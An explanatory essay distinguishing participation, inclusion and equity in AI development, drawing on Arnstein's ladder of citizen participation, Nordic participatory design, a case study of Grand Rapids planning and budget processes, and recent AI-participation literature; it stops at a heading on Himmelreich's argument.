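# Participation, Inclusion and Equity in AI Development: Why They Differ and How to Evaluate Each

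## What participation, inclusion and equity each mean

Participatory AI brings people from outside a development team into decisions about what an AI system is for, what data it learns from, how to test it, and whether to use it at all. They may be patients, tenants, job applicants, or speakers of a language that the system handles badly. City governments, charities, universities and companies all run such projects, and *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 of them. Participation, inclusion and equity are separate properties, and a project can have one without the others. Participation appeals to people partly because they expect it to open the way to AI that is also inclusive and equitable, an expectation described in *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022).

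A hypothetical company sells software for ranking job applications. Before release, it pays twelve people to try the tool over two afternoons. The panel includes people of different ages, ethnic groups and incomes, and two members are blind. They comment on the wording of the application form and the message sent to unsuccessful candidates, and the company rewrites both. The company doesn't ask them which past hiring decisions the software should learn from or what score should earn an interview. Six months after release, applicants who spent years out of work caring for a child or parent get interviews half as often as equally qualified applicants who did not.

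The panel's membership was encouraging for inclusion. Participation was weak, because the company took some of the panel's advice on wording but made every decision itself. Carers fare badly in hiring, which is a problem of equity that no description of the panel would have revealed.

### The terms

Participation means knowingly taking part in an activity meant to inform or make decisions about a system. The twelve panel members participated, but the past applicants whose CVs trained the software did not, because they didn't know anyone was building it. Some scholars define participation more broadly and also count people whose social media posts end up in a dataset. Birhane and colleagues object that participation needs some agency and intention: "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating."

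Mushkani sets a stricter test for the catalogue of projects. A project qualifies only if it has a documented mechanism for stakeholders to influence decisions, which rules out passive data collection and ordinary user testing. A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, is affected by it, or supplies it with data or labour. The test works well for deciding what belongs in a catalogue, but it is less convenient for comparing projects because it makes influence part of the definition of participation, and how much influence participants had is usually what people dispute. Under the looser definition, the hiring panel was a weak form of participation.

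Inclusion concerns who is represented in a dataset, group or process, and whether anyone has removed the barriers to their being there. Inclusion in data is different from inclusion in a process. The company could add ten thousand carers' CVs to its training data without speaking to any carers, or seat three carers on the panel while the software still learned from records in which carers hardly appear. Better data collection would fix the gap in the records, and childcare, evening meetings or a travel allowance might help carers take part in the process. Birhane and colleagues note that the people whom invitations miss are typically the very worst off: those with low literacy, no spare time or no connection to the right networks. Being present is also not the same as participating, since a person can belong to a group and never vote, write or act in it.

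Influence is how much people's input affects a decision. It has four levels: people have no say, an organisation consults them (asks for their views but makes the decision itself), they share the decision with the organisation, or they control it.

Equity means a fair distribution of a system's benefits, errors and burdens, taking account of existing disadvantage. For the hiring tool, the benefits are interviews, the errors are good candidates turned away, and the burdens include the extra hour that a blind applicant may spend completing the form. Existing disadvantage matters because a rule can treat all applicants alike and still affect some groups more than others. For example, a rule that marks down every employment gap of more than a year falls mostly on people who left work to look after someone. People disagree about which distribution is fair, so a claim of equity is vague until its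 author specifies the distribution.

Equity in this sense means fair outcomes. Procedural fairness concerns how people reach a decision, specifically whether those with a stake in it were heard and whether the same rules applied to everyone. Even if the company had let the panel set the interview cut-off, given each member equal time to speak and held a vote, a panel with only one carer could still have voted for a rule that excludes carers. An engineer who noticed the gap in interview rates, on the other hand, might fix it alone, without a fair procedure. Fair procedure may still be worth having for other reasons. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists it among the motives for participatory work, along with learning from participants and shifting power towards people who have less of it.

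### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known attempt to grade how much say people have comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked eight kinds of involvement by how far citizens could determine the result. These eight rungs fall into three bands, and can also be grouped fairly naturally into the four steps of influence.

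| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's band | Step of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern and manage the programme | Citizen power | Controls the decision |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a clear majority of seats, with specified powers | Citizen power | Controls the decision |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share the planning | Citizen power | Shares the decision |
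| 5. Placation | Residents sit on boards and advise; officials decide | Tokenism | Consulted |
| 4. Consultation | Officials gather opinions through surveys and hearings | Tokenism | Consulted |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans, with no channel for a reply | Tokenism | No say |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" residents instead of their conditions | Nonparticipation | No say |
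| 1. Manipulation | Officials use advisory committees to engineer support | Nonparticipation | No say |

Arnstein's central claim is that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and "maintains the status quo". The second charge is stronger, because such participation lets officials say they considered every side even though only some sides benefit, which makes the existing arrangement easier to defend.

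A meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, illustrates the charge. Elected residents, most of whom were attending three to five meetings a week, spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children ("tot-lots"). The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When several black representatives pointed this out, the official gave a long technical account of land costs that most of the residents clearly did not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. Black residents were present and took part knowingly, but their district still got half as many playgrounds as the white one.

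On the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder, citizens share power. Philadelphia residents, angry at a 400-page grant application written without them, threatened to mobilise against it. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners, and the right to negotiate over every plan before it reached the city council. New Haven residents won eleven of twenty-one seats and control of $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant, though the city council kept a final veto. By Arnstein's count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power, and all but one did so after angry demands from citizens.

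One of Arnstein's examples complicates the claim about the status quo. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which nobody else nearby would do, and the programme switched to creating credit institutions. Arnstein classes this as consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder, yet it changed the plan. The claim is easier to defend if it is about guarantees, since people who are only consulted may get what they need, but nobody is obliged to provide it.

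Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was crude. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and hiring local people could belong on any rung, depending on the motive. Tritter and McCallum (2006), writing about health services in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, raise a different objection. They argue that the ladder reduces involvement to a contest for power. It therefore overlooks that a service may improve by combining what patients and professionals know, whoever makes the final decision, and that for some people taking part is itself the goal. A patient who joins a hospital group to understand an illness better, for example, can do so without helping to decide the budget.

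*A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Varwell, 2022), which surveys 69 works, records further criticisms from Tritter and McCallum. They argue that the ladder conflates the method of involvement, the type of user and the outcome. They also say it lacks "snakes", the ways involvement can slide backwards, as when one group of users comes to dominate the rest. They wanted a "mosaic" of several ladders joined by bridges, but Varwell notes that they neither illustrated it nor explained how to use it.

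These objections are reasons not to treat the ladder as a complete account of participation or assume that higher is always better, but they don't show that power is unimportant. A scale can measure power alone and leave knowledge, method and outcome to separate questions, and four steps suit that purpose better than eight. Several of Arnstein's lower rungs differ mainly in the organisers' motives, which outsiders can seldom establish from a project's published account. They can more easily find out who had the power to decide. That power can also vary within one project. The hiring company consulted its panel about wording but gave it no say over training data, so a single grade for the whole project would be misleading.

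Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, use a similar spectrum with the steps consult, include, collaborate and own. It has no step for people without any say, and its second step uses "include" for a degree of power, which is easy to confuse with inclusion in the sense of who is present. They also caution that the spectrum describes projects and does not imply that every project should hand over ownership, which applies to any such scale.

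### From Norwegian factories to machine learning

Participation entered computing through trade unions. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine new technology from the workers' side, and the resulting project ran from 1971 to 1973. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) lists technology agreements, textbooks and training programmes among its results. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the union's leaders and members, and *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) credits this collaboration with leading to a national agreement on unions' rights in the design and deployment of new workplace technology. A separate programme between unions and employers led to a 1977 Norwegian law that gave workers a right to information about planned systems and stressed their participation in design. Workers' influence therefore had some backing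 in law and contract, regardless of individual designers' views.

Swedish and Danish projects took up the same aim later in the decade. UTOPIA, a Nordic project that ran from 1981 to 1984, went further and tried to design the technology itself. Newspaper graphic workers helped specify a page-making system, using cardboard boxes as stand-ins for laser printers because formal diagrams had proved too abstract. The vendor ran short of money before finishing a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig concluded that UTOPIA had supported the graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. The typists who keyed in journalists' copy, most of them women, also had a stake in the new system. A report from within the project discussed how the system could benefit their jobs, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of that view in the work agreements. The graphic workers had influence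 over the design, but the process fell short on inclusion.

According to the same account, responsibility for democracy at work gradually shifted from institutions to the conscience of individual developers from the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, according to Birhane and colleagues, large American companies had adopted participatory design to get better office products at lower cost, whether or not the people who helped design them benefited.

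AI researchers largely missed all this. They began to need non-experts in large numbers only once systems learned from data, and then mostly to label images and text. Calls for a fuller role came after evidence of harm in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring, and by 2020 they had reached the field's main conferences. *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* (Kulynych, Madras and colleagues, 2020), a workshop held that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), started from the imbalance of power between designers and the people who live with a system's decisions, often with no way to contest them. According to ICML's listing of the workshop, research on algorithmic fairness often favours centralised solutions, which give designers still more power. Sloane and colleagues (2020) warned, much as Arnstein had about urban renewal, that engagement could make matters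 worse. They pointed to urban design, where consulting stakeholders often legitimises unjust plans.

### Five questions for any project

Earlier frameworks include good questions about how organisers arrange participation. The political scientist Archon Fung, in a typology that Mushkani summarises, asks who participates, how they deliberate and what authority they hold. Delgado and colleagues ask why a project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form their involvement takes. A panel of carers with a binding vote on the interview cut-off would do well on both sets of questions, even if the company then shelved the product. Birhane and colleagues ask what participants own and how they benefit, which is closer to asking about the consequences of participation.

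Five questions cover both the arrangement and its consequences: who was included, what they did, what they could decide, what changed because of them, and who gained or lost.

Asking who was included means looking at datasets as well as meetings, and at who was missing. Asking what they did distinguishes participation from mere presence, and labelling CVs for pay from arguing over what the labels should be. Asking what they could decide places them on the scale of influence, separately for each decision. What changed because of them has to be asked separately, because formal authority predicts it only imperfectly. Denver's residents had no right to decide but altered a programme, while the graphic workers in UTOPIA shaped a specification that never became a commercial product. It is also hard to establish what changed because of them, since that depends on what the organisers would have done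 anyway.

Equity concerns who gained or lost from a system, including people who took no part in developing it, such as typists, or carers whom hiring software passes over. Most of the evidence, such as interview rates by group, appears after release, when the panel has finished its work and the workshop report is complete.

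## City planning in Grand Rapids: where participation and inclusion were first separated

The distinction between participation and inclusion reached AI research from city planning. Birhane and colleagues cite it when they warn that people often confuse the two, although by inclusion they mean only that someone belongs to a group. Quick and Feldman (2011), in *Distinguishing Participation and Inclusion*, meant something more demanding by inclusion. They wanted to explain why residents of Grand Rapids, Michigan, welcomed some of the city's attempts to involve them and were furious about others, and they concluded that officials had been using one name for two different practices.

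### The study and its definitions

Grand Rapids had about 194,000 people at the time, and its managers were unusually keen to involve residents. Quick and Feldman, who study public management, drew on fieldwork that began in 1998 and included more than 100 interviews with 46 people. Fourteen were city employees, and the other 32 included neighbourhood organisers, business representatives, consultants, elected officials and ordinary residents. Ten of the 46 gave six or more interviews. One or both researchers visited the city eleven times between 2001 and 2010, observed 17 meetings and events, and read minutes, budgets and press coverage.

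They placed fourteen of the city's decision-making processes on a chart, with participation on one axis and inclusion on the other, and found several in every quadrant. They closely compared one process from each quadrant, choosing those for which they had especially strong data and which their interviewees thought exceptional.

Quick and Feldman define participation as the effort to get more public input on the content of a policy. A city increases it by inviting many people, making meetings easy to attend, hearing from a representative cross-section, and letting the input affect the decision. Inclusion means continuously building a community of residents, officials and experts who work out together what the problem is, how to make the decision and what to do, then move on to the next problem. They draw on research on "communities of practice", groups that form through doing something together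 and whose members need not live in the same place or share an ethnicity. On this view, every method of consulting the public creates some kind of community, and a bad method creates a community of people who feel shut out.

Quick and Feldman use "inclusion" differently from its everyday sense of who is represented. They acknowledge the difference and worry that readers will think them dismissive of diversity. They count interpreters, childcare and help with transport as participation, because these widen the range of people giving input. Much of what they call inclusion is closer to lasting influence, particularly over the agenda. Using their term for AI without their definition will quickly lead to mistakes. A speech dataset covering forty dialects is inclusive in the everyday sense, but it would not count as inclusive under their definition unless speakers of those dialects also helped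 decide what to build.

### The Master Plan

In 2001 Grand Rapids began writing a new master plan, the document that guides land use, for the first time in nearly four decades. Politicians and planners had written the earlier ones in private. This time about 3,000 people took part, through hundreds of meetings. The mayor appointed a steering committee of 31 people from a range of interest groups, which hired the consultants and decided how to proceed, with advice from city staff. Residents described their neighbourhoods, their journeys to work and the places they wanted to protect. Planners turned these descriptions into drawings and draft policies, then checked them with residents.

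Residents changed the procedure as well as the plan. At early meetings they kept raising the quality of new development and whether it would suit its surroundings, so the planners proposed an extra series of discussions on development guidelines, which the final plan included. The last public meeting was called "It's a Plan!", but the document on display was still marked "DRAFT", and the committee's chair invited comments. The elected City Commission then approved the plan with little difficulty. Residents shared the decision with the steering committee, which controlled the process, and the commission, which kept the final vote.

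After the vote, hundreds of residents helped staff rewrite the zoning rules, which the city adopted in 2008, and six neighbourhoods produced their own plans. When managers later organised an update, they aimed for half the participants to have worked on an earlier process and half to be new.

*The Role of the Public Manager in Inclusion* (Feldman and Khademian, 2007) describes a master plan in an unnamed "Midwest City" whose dates and details match those of Grand Rapids's plan. According to the paper, the manager in charge knew that people would bring complaints unrelated to land use, so they made sure that staff from departments such as police, streets and parks came to every meeting and followed up on those complaints.

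The Master Plan scores high on Quick and Feldman's version of inclusion, but it is hard to say how inclusive it was in the ordinary sense. One member of the steering committee said in 2001 that many chairs at the table were still empty, but Quick and Feldman don't break down the 3,000 participants by race or income, so it is unclear who was missing.

### Two rounds of budget cuts

Within two years of finishing the plan, the city was losing money fast, as local income tax revenue and state funding fell. It expected to cut $11 million from the budget for the year starting in July 2005. Senior managers felt they already knew the views of people who came to meetings, and wanted to hear from "the silent majority" who didn't.

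A survey team therefore telephoned 759 randomly selected households and asked whether the city should stop, reduce, maintain or increase funding for each of 42 services. Another 132 people came to four open meetings, where they used remote controls to choose between pairs of services. The voting took up to ninety minutes, and the organisers allowed no discussion until it was over. People shouted that nobody could choose between community services and running the parks, and one man threw down his remote and refused to pick it up.

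The survey researchers ranked the services by popularity, and managers looked for cuts at the bottom of the list. Residents' answers largely determined where the cuts fell, an unusually direct effect for a consultation. The City Commission passed the budget five to two. Many residents were still angry. They said the consultation had forced them to appear to approve cuts they opposed, and had produced the wrong cuts, notably the closure of public swimming pools.

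The complaint about the pools is partly about equity. A random sample represents the city as a whole, and most households may never use a public pool. If a city decides which services to cut by their average support, it can cut one that matters a great deal to a few neighbourhoods and keep one that matters slightly to everybody. Neighbourhood groups organised their own forums, studied how the budget worked, and persuaded the commission to make a few changes, including reinstating the pools.

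A few months later the city had to find another $11 million. This time it appointed a group of Citizen Budget Advisors and invited the loudest critics of the survey to join. The 21 who accepted varied in income, race, ethnicity and neighbourhood, and disagreed about taxes, trade unions and whether to subsidise recreation for poorer residents.

The city expected the Advisors to recommend specific cuts and give advice on public participation. They dismissed the facilitator the city had appointed, chose their own chair, and decided against further public meetings because they thought long discussions among themselves would produce better decisions. Between sessions they talked to people they knew around the city. They also dropped the line-by-line approach and asked what kind of city they wanted Grand Rapids to be. One Advisor recalled that they could have argued forever about which pool to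 close, but they could answer whether children should have a pool.

Within four months the Advisors had reduced a three-inch binder of figures to a ten-page report. Most of the report set out principles for this and later budgets, such as promoting social equity and protecting assets the community would need in the long run. Managers cited the principles in their budget and made several cuts to fit them, including laying off senior colleagues they had wanted to keep. The commission again voted five to two, with very little controversy. Formally the city had only consulted the Advisors, but the Advisors controlled their own process and strongly influenced the result.

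### Why 21 critics carried more weight than 759 households

By the usual standards of opinion research, the survey was much better. It reached far more people and sampled households at random, whereas senior managers and commissioners picked the Advisors. Quick and Feldman's explanation is that the Advisors' process was less participatory but more inclusive, and that residents cared more about inclusion. They identify three features that the Advisors and the Master Plan shared and the survey lacked.

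They call one of these "engaging multiple ways of knowing", which means letting people combine technical, political and personal knowledge of a problem. The Advisors could combine the city's accounts with what they knew about life in a neighbourhood without a pool. For the Master Plan, staff handed out a glossary of planning terms so that newcomers could follow the planners, but newcomers didn't have to use those terms themselves. The telephone survey, by contrast, gave people four possible replies per service and no way to explain their choice.

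Another inclusive practice is "coproducing the process and content of decision making". Survey respondents could move a service up or down the ranking, but they couldn't object to the ranking itself. The Advisors rejected the question they had been given. The managers accepted this, answered the Advisors' own questions instead of giving them bulk information, and helped draft their report.

The last is "temporal openness," which means that participants can return to earlier disputes and leave unfinished business for a later process. The Advisors concluded that no single budget could stop parks from being an easy target, so the city set up a parks and recreation panel, which several Advisors joined. Quick and Feldman suggest that this openness also reduces fatigue, because people are more willing to come back when they can see their work leading to something.

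The comparison between the two budgets is the strongest part of the study. The topic, the expected shortfall and the commission's vote were the same, so none of them can explain why only one budget caused an uproar. Other differences between the budgets might explain it. Laying off senior managers is probably easier for the public to accept than closing swimming pools, whoever recommends it. The order of events matters too. The survey came just after the Master Plan, which had led residents to expect a serious hearing, so it may have looked worse by comparison. The Advisors met after the city had already backed down over the pools.

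Inviting opponents to join is also an old way of quietening them. A senior manager told the researchers that the city's habit was to "take the loudest complainers and bring them inside the tent". Quick and Feldman address the charge that the city co-opted the Advisors by using their involvement to legitimise cuts they had not chosen. They reply that managers gave the Advisors better information and then followed advice that the managers themselves disagreed with or found painful. They allow that inclusive processes may involve co-optation in an older sense, from the sociologist Philip Selznick, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership to head off a threat. But they argue that such processes stabilise a continuing forum in which people can disagree productively, rather than the power of any one organisation.

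The layoffs are good evidence that the Advisors had some real influence. But the evidence that the managers acted reluctantly comes mostly from the managers, who had an interest in appearing to be good listeners. The reply also covers only the 21 people in the group. Everyone else had lost their most effective spokespeople to a group that had decided not to hold public meetings. The calm that followed may have reflected approval, or there may have been few people left to organise a protest.

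### The golf course

The fourth case followed from the Advisors' work, and it complicates the claim that inclusion builds something lasting. Members of the new parks panel asked about rumours that the city might sell Indian Trails, a plain, cheap municipal golf course. City staff assured them that a sale would require a public vote, so the panel left the subject out of its final report in March 2007. Three months later, a proposal to look for a buyer appeared on the City Commission's agenda with less than a day's public notice. After little discussion, commissioners voted seven to nil to spend up to $100,000 on marketing the property.

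Residents had no say, and those with the most to lose were not well off. Golfers who were poor or non-white were the most likely to choose Indian Trails over other local courses, and people from nearby lower-income neighbourhoods used it for hiking and winter sports. According to The Golf Wire, a trade outlet, the course had been one of the few in Michigan open to non-white golfers between the Second World War and the late 1960s. Commissioners received many calls and emails, the local newspaper attacked both the proposed sale and how the vote was held, and the city eventually dropped the sale.

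Quick and Feldman rightly present Indian Trails as an example of low participation and low inclusion. Yet the city had spent six years building the kind of community they describe, and the panel it affected had grown out of one of their best examples. The panel had knowledge, contacts and public standing, but no power to make commissioners wait for it. Inclusion in Quick and Feldman's sense doesn't guarantee that kind of power, which the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder require. Those six years may still have helped residents to object so quickly and in such numbers, though the study doesn't test this.

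### What four cases can support

Quick and Feldman make two claims, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. One claim is that participation and inclusion can vary independently. A clear example of each without the other is enough to establish this, and the two budgets provide those examples. The researchers placed the fourteen processes on their chart by judgement, so the exact positions are open to argument, but it is hard to see how anyone using their definition of inclusion could rate the telephone survey highly on it.

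Quick and Feldman also claim that, in these cases, inclusion did more than participation to make residents see a process and its results as legitimate. This claim needs much more evidence than one city can provide. The researchers chose cases that their interviewees already considered exceptional. People in Grand Rapids revered the Master Plan and denounced the Indian Trails vote as undemocratic, so finding that they were happier with the Master Plan is a weak test. Quick and Feldman also identified the three features of inclusion by comparing these same cases, so they had no separate case on which to test their explanation.

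They judged satisfaction from interviews, the local press, and the public response when each proposal reached the commission. All three sources favour people who speak up. The survey was meant to reach everyone else, but there is no evidence of whether the 759 households preferred the Advisors' budget to their own.

Quick and Feldman recommend attending to both participation and inclusion, and their study does not imply that more inclusion is always better. Feldman and Khademian had already warned that even substantial inclusion may not suit every policy. A group that meets for months will tend to consist of people who have their evenings free.

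Satisfaction is also a poor guide to equity, as the later history of the Master Plan suggests. In its 2022 *Request for Proposals Community Master Plan*, which sought consultants for a replacement, the City of Grand Rapids judged the 2002 plan a success and credited it with ending zoning that allowed only single-family houses. It also described investment in areas with more poor or non-white residents as "woefully disparate", with less spent on infrastructure, housing and parks. The city traced this gap to redlining (the denial of loans in black neighbourhoods), urban renewal and freeway building, so the plan can hardly have created it. But the gap remained two decades after the planning process that residents admired most. When about 530 people reviewed the old plan at the city's request in 2020, they wanted its successor to pay more attention to equity and housing.

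The City Commission approved that successor, the City of Grand Rapids' *Bridge to Our Future* (2024), in December 2024, after four years of work with more than 4,700 participants. This time officials recorded who took part. In the first main round, according to the city's *Community Engagement Summary*, 30 per cent of participants were Hispanic, compared with 16 per cent of the city's population. Only 4 per cent had a high-school diploma as their highest qualification, compared with 22 per cent of the population.

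## The argument that AI projects confuse the three aims

Birhane and colleagues argue for separating participation from inclusion in one short paragraph, where they warn that people often confuse the two. They give several arguments, which don't all support the same conclusion.

### From silent members to refusal

Birhane and colleagues begin with the example of a silent member, who belongs to a group without ever acting in it. Membership may make participation easier but doesn't guarantee it, so they conclude that inclusion needs separate attention, particularly to barriers such as racism, patriarchy and poverty.

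They then point out that no invitation reaches everyone, so every attempt to include some people leaves others out. One AI researcher told Delgado and colleagues that their team had started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. This is a good reason to ask who is missing from a project, but it shows that inclusion is always partial, not that inclusion differs from participation.

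Participants also sometimes need to exclude others in order to speak safely and openly. Warehouse workers discussing scheduling software, for instance, would probably say more without their managers in the room. Keeping the managers out would make the meeting less inclusive but let the workers participate more fully. An organiser who pursues only inclusion may therefore get less participation.

Finally, Birhane and colleagues count deliberate abstention, collective refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. Their main example is the Māori community's refusal to share language recordings with companies. They also cite a study of older adults who declined to join a technology project meant to reduce social isolation. Refusal also shows that participation differs from inclusion, because people who refuse can influence a project without joining it, just as silent members can be included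 without participating.

Not every absence should count as participation, because organisers could then claim success when nobody attended. Birhane and colleagues require that participants know they are participating, which helps distinguish people who deliberately turn down an invitation in protest from people who never received one. An attendance list doesn't show this difference, so a claim of refusal needs other evidence, such as a public statement or a withheld dataset.

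There is less support for the claim that people often confuse the two aims. Birhane and colleagues cite only Quick and Feldman's study of Grand Rapids for it. But it is easy to find writing about AI that conflates them. Delgado and colleagues describe two broad motives for participatory work: getting better results, and the belief that including affected people is right in itself. The second motive makes inclusion the reason for participation, so an organiser who holds it could easily assume that inviting people achieves both.

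### The missing argument about equity

Elsewhere in their paper, Birhane and colleagues say that people conflate participation with both inclusion and equity, but they argue the point only for inclusion. Equity needs a separate argument because it concerns a system's results, regardless of who was involved in developing it.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, use a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls that helps to supply it. Rawls describes three relationships between a procedure and a fair outcome:

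- **Perfect procedural justice:** One person cuts a cake and takes the last slice. Equal slices are the fair outcome, and the procedure reliably produces them.
- **Imperfect procedural justice:** A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but no set of rules can guarantee that it will.
- **Pure procedural justice:** In a fair bet, no outcome is right in advance, so whatever the dice produce is fair.

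Wielinga and Buijsman classify AI design with the trial. People can usually describe a bad result, such as software that rejects qualified applicants, but no design process can rule it out. A fair trial can convict an innocent person, and a biased judge can acquit one. Similarly, the hiring panel could have voted for a rule that excludes carers, and an engineer working alone could have fixed the gap in interviews. Anyone who offers a good consultation as proof of equity is treating AI design like the cake or the bet, where following a fair procedure guarantees a fair result.

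One of Birhane and colleagues' case studies, the Data Cards Playbook, illustrates the problem. It is a set of group activities for documenting datasets so that more people can understand and check them. Participants can improve the quality of the data and, indirectly, the accuracy of systems that learn from it. But the organisers set the tasks in advance, and nothing prevents someone from using the improved data in a system that targets refugees, who could be worse off if the system is more accurate.

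The comparison with a trial fits less well when people disagree about what outcome would be fair. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, discusses Wong's argument that defining algorithmic fairness is partly a political question, which people should settle democratically. For example, before anyone can measure whether hiring software is fair, job applicants might have to decide whether fairness requires equal interview rates or equal error rates. Participation would then help to define equity but wouldn't be enough to achieve it, because whether the software meets the chosen standard is a question of fact, which a vote can't settle.

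### Four meanings of inclusion

Researchers also disagree about what inclusion means. *Methods for Inclusion* also distinguishes inclusion from participation, but in a different way. The paper comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and other organisations. It describes participation as getting other people involved, without specifying who, for how long or why. It describes inclusion as participation that also tackles exclusion and gives people of many backgrounds the power to make decisions.

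Suppose a transport agency asks forty disabled passengers to spend an afternoon ranking three finished designs for a journey-planning app, then never contacts them again. Whether this counts as inclusion depends on the definition.

| Source | What inclusion means | Was the afternoon inclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | Belonging to a group, whether or not one acts in it | Yes |
| Quick and Feldman | Building a lasting community that shapes both the process and the decision | No, because the relationship ended after one meeting |
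| Partnership on AI | Participation that addresses exclusion and gives people power over decisions | Partly, because it reached people whom designers often overlook but gave them little power |
| Delgado and colleagues | A level of participation above consultation, at which people deliberate about set options | No, because ranking options is only consultation |

The definitions also imply different relationships between participation and inclusion. For Birhane and colleagues, a silent member is included but doesn't participate. Partnership on AI treats inclusion as a type of participation, so that member would not be included. Quick and Feldman treat participation and inclusion as independent scales, while Delgado and colleagues put inclusion on a single scale of participation. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree about what happened in a project and still disagree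 about whether it was inclusive.

More recent writing has not settled the matter. *Reframing Participation* (Villari and Scupelli, 2026), presented at the Participatory Design Conference in June, describes inclusion as a "fragile, situated, and ongoing democratic obligation", which is close to Quick and Feldman's view.

Park's *Making AI Inclusive*, a set of principles for Partnership on AI, defends the broader definition of participation, which covers any direct or indirect contribution to an AI system, even an unknowing one. Park wants developers to recognise these contributions as work, ask for consent and offer payment. But under this definition, a company could describe everyone whose posts it collected as a participant. People can deserve payment for supplying data or labour whether or not anyone calls them participants, so the narrower definition doesn't weaken their claim to it.

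However the terms are used, an organiser can bring people into a discussion without giving them influence, as Partnership on AI found in 2019. It worked with the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, which convened three panels in Seattle to review a draft report on how developers should document machine learning systems. The panels represented communities that developers seldom consult, and the lab paid panellists for their time. Partnership on AI valued their comments but acknowledged that the method could not guarantee that a final product would reflect those comments.

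None of the four definitions guarantees a fair outcome either. Even a lasting community with real power over decisions may choose a system that treats outsiders badly. So whichever definition is used, it is a mistake to treat evidence that people were present as proof that they had influence, or evidence of either as proof that the system is fair.

### Work, consultation and justice

The broad view of participation owes much to *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* by Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), the published version of their 2020 paper. They argue that machine learning already depends on much participation that developers rarely acknowledge, and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

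Participation as work includes web users classifying photographs to prove they are human, which also produces training data. It also includes people transcribing pictures of receipts by hand for some apps that claim to use AI. Sloane and colleagues recommend that companies ask such contributors for consent, let them opt out and offer them compensation.

In participation as consultation, designers ask stakeholders for their views during a short project. This can fail because the designers invite the wrong people or don't know how to run a useful session. It can also become a formality. For example, if a city requires workshops before it approves a building, developers may hold them and ignore what people say.

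Participation as justice involves longer partnerships that tackle the structural causes of harm. Sloane and colleagues also include resistance by people outside the design process, such as tenants in Brooklyn who stopped their landlord's secretive plan for facial recognition. The researchers doubt that companies can easily practise this kind of participation, because it conflicts with their need for profit.

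Participation-washing means presenting weak, predetermined or unacknowledged involvement as real participation. Sloane and colleagues compare it to international development projects in which powerful agencies manufacture the consent of local communities. Participation-washing can mislead outsiders, and Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* reports a warning from Alex Ahmed that participation can also defuse protest by offering people symbolic power instead of real power.

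Sloane and colleagues also explain why the problem may worsen as a product succeeds. A company might consult nurses at one hospital about software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, then sell it to five hundred other hospitals. Consulting nurses at each one would add costs that the company hopes to avoid by selling the same product everywhere. It could still truthfully advertise the software as "designed with nurses", although most nurses who use it had no part in designing it.

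The division into work, consultation and justice helps identify people whom other accounts leave out, but it doesn't classify projects neatly, because work describes what people do, consultation describes how much say they have, and justice describes what the project is for. A content moderator could label posts for pay, advise on the labelling rules and campaign for better conditions in the same job. The phrase "participation as justice" may also bring back the confusion between participation and equity. A long partnership committed to justice can still produce a system that makes more errors for one group than another. Sloane and colleagues propose a public database of failed participatory projects, which would help show how often that happens.

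### The case for keeping the aims together

Some philosophers see participation as part of justice. Nancy Fraser argues that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning social arrangements that allow everyone to take part in social life as peers. On this view, people can't do this if they are too poor to act independently or if others treat them as inferior, so proper participation requires a fair distribution of resources. The American Planning Association's *Revisiting Arnstein's Ladder* summarises a similar proposal by Blue, Rosol and Fast, whose account of justice in planning combines redistribution, recognition of different cultures and participation.

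Iris Marion Young used the term "internal exclusion" for cases where people are present but not heard. A member of an advisory panel may attend every meeting while the others talk over them or dismiss their way of speaking as emotional, and counting who attends would not detect this.

Young also gives a reason to care about participation whatever its results. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain, Young thinks a just society lets people develop and use their abilities, express their experience, and help determine the conditions in which they act. On this view, excluding people from decisions that govern their lives is unjust even if the decisions are good. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that people should have a say over AI systems that shape what they do, and that decision-makers must also show they are willing to consider those people's needs.

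Fraser and Young give good reasons to think that justice involves more than a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. But someone who accepts Fraser's theory still has to ask separately whether people have enough money, whether others respect them and whether they have a say, because a project can provide one without the others. Young's unheard panel member, for example, is included but has no influence.

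A more practical argument for pursuing the three aims together is that failure in one can undermine the others. People with little money often have little time for meetings, designers who never meet them may build systems that serve them badly, and those systems can leave them poorer still. Paying people to attend may achieve little if nobody listens to them, and an engineer's fix may not last if the people it helps have no way to object when someone removes it. Organisers still need to measure the aims separately to know which one is failing.

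### Himmelreich's case against more participation

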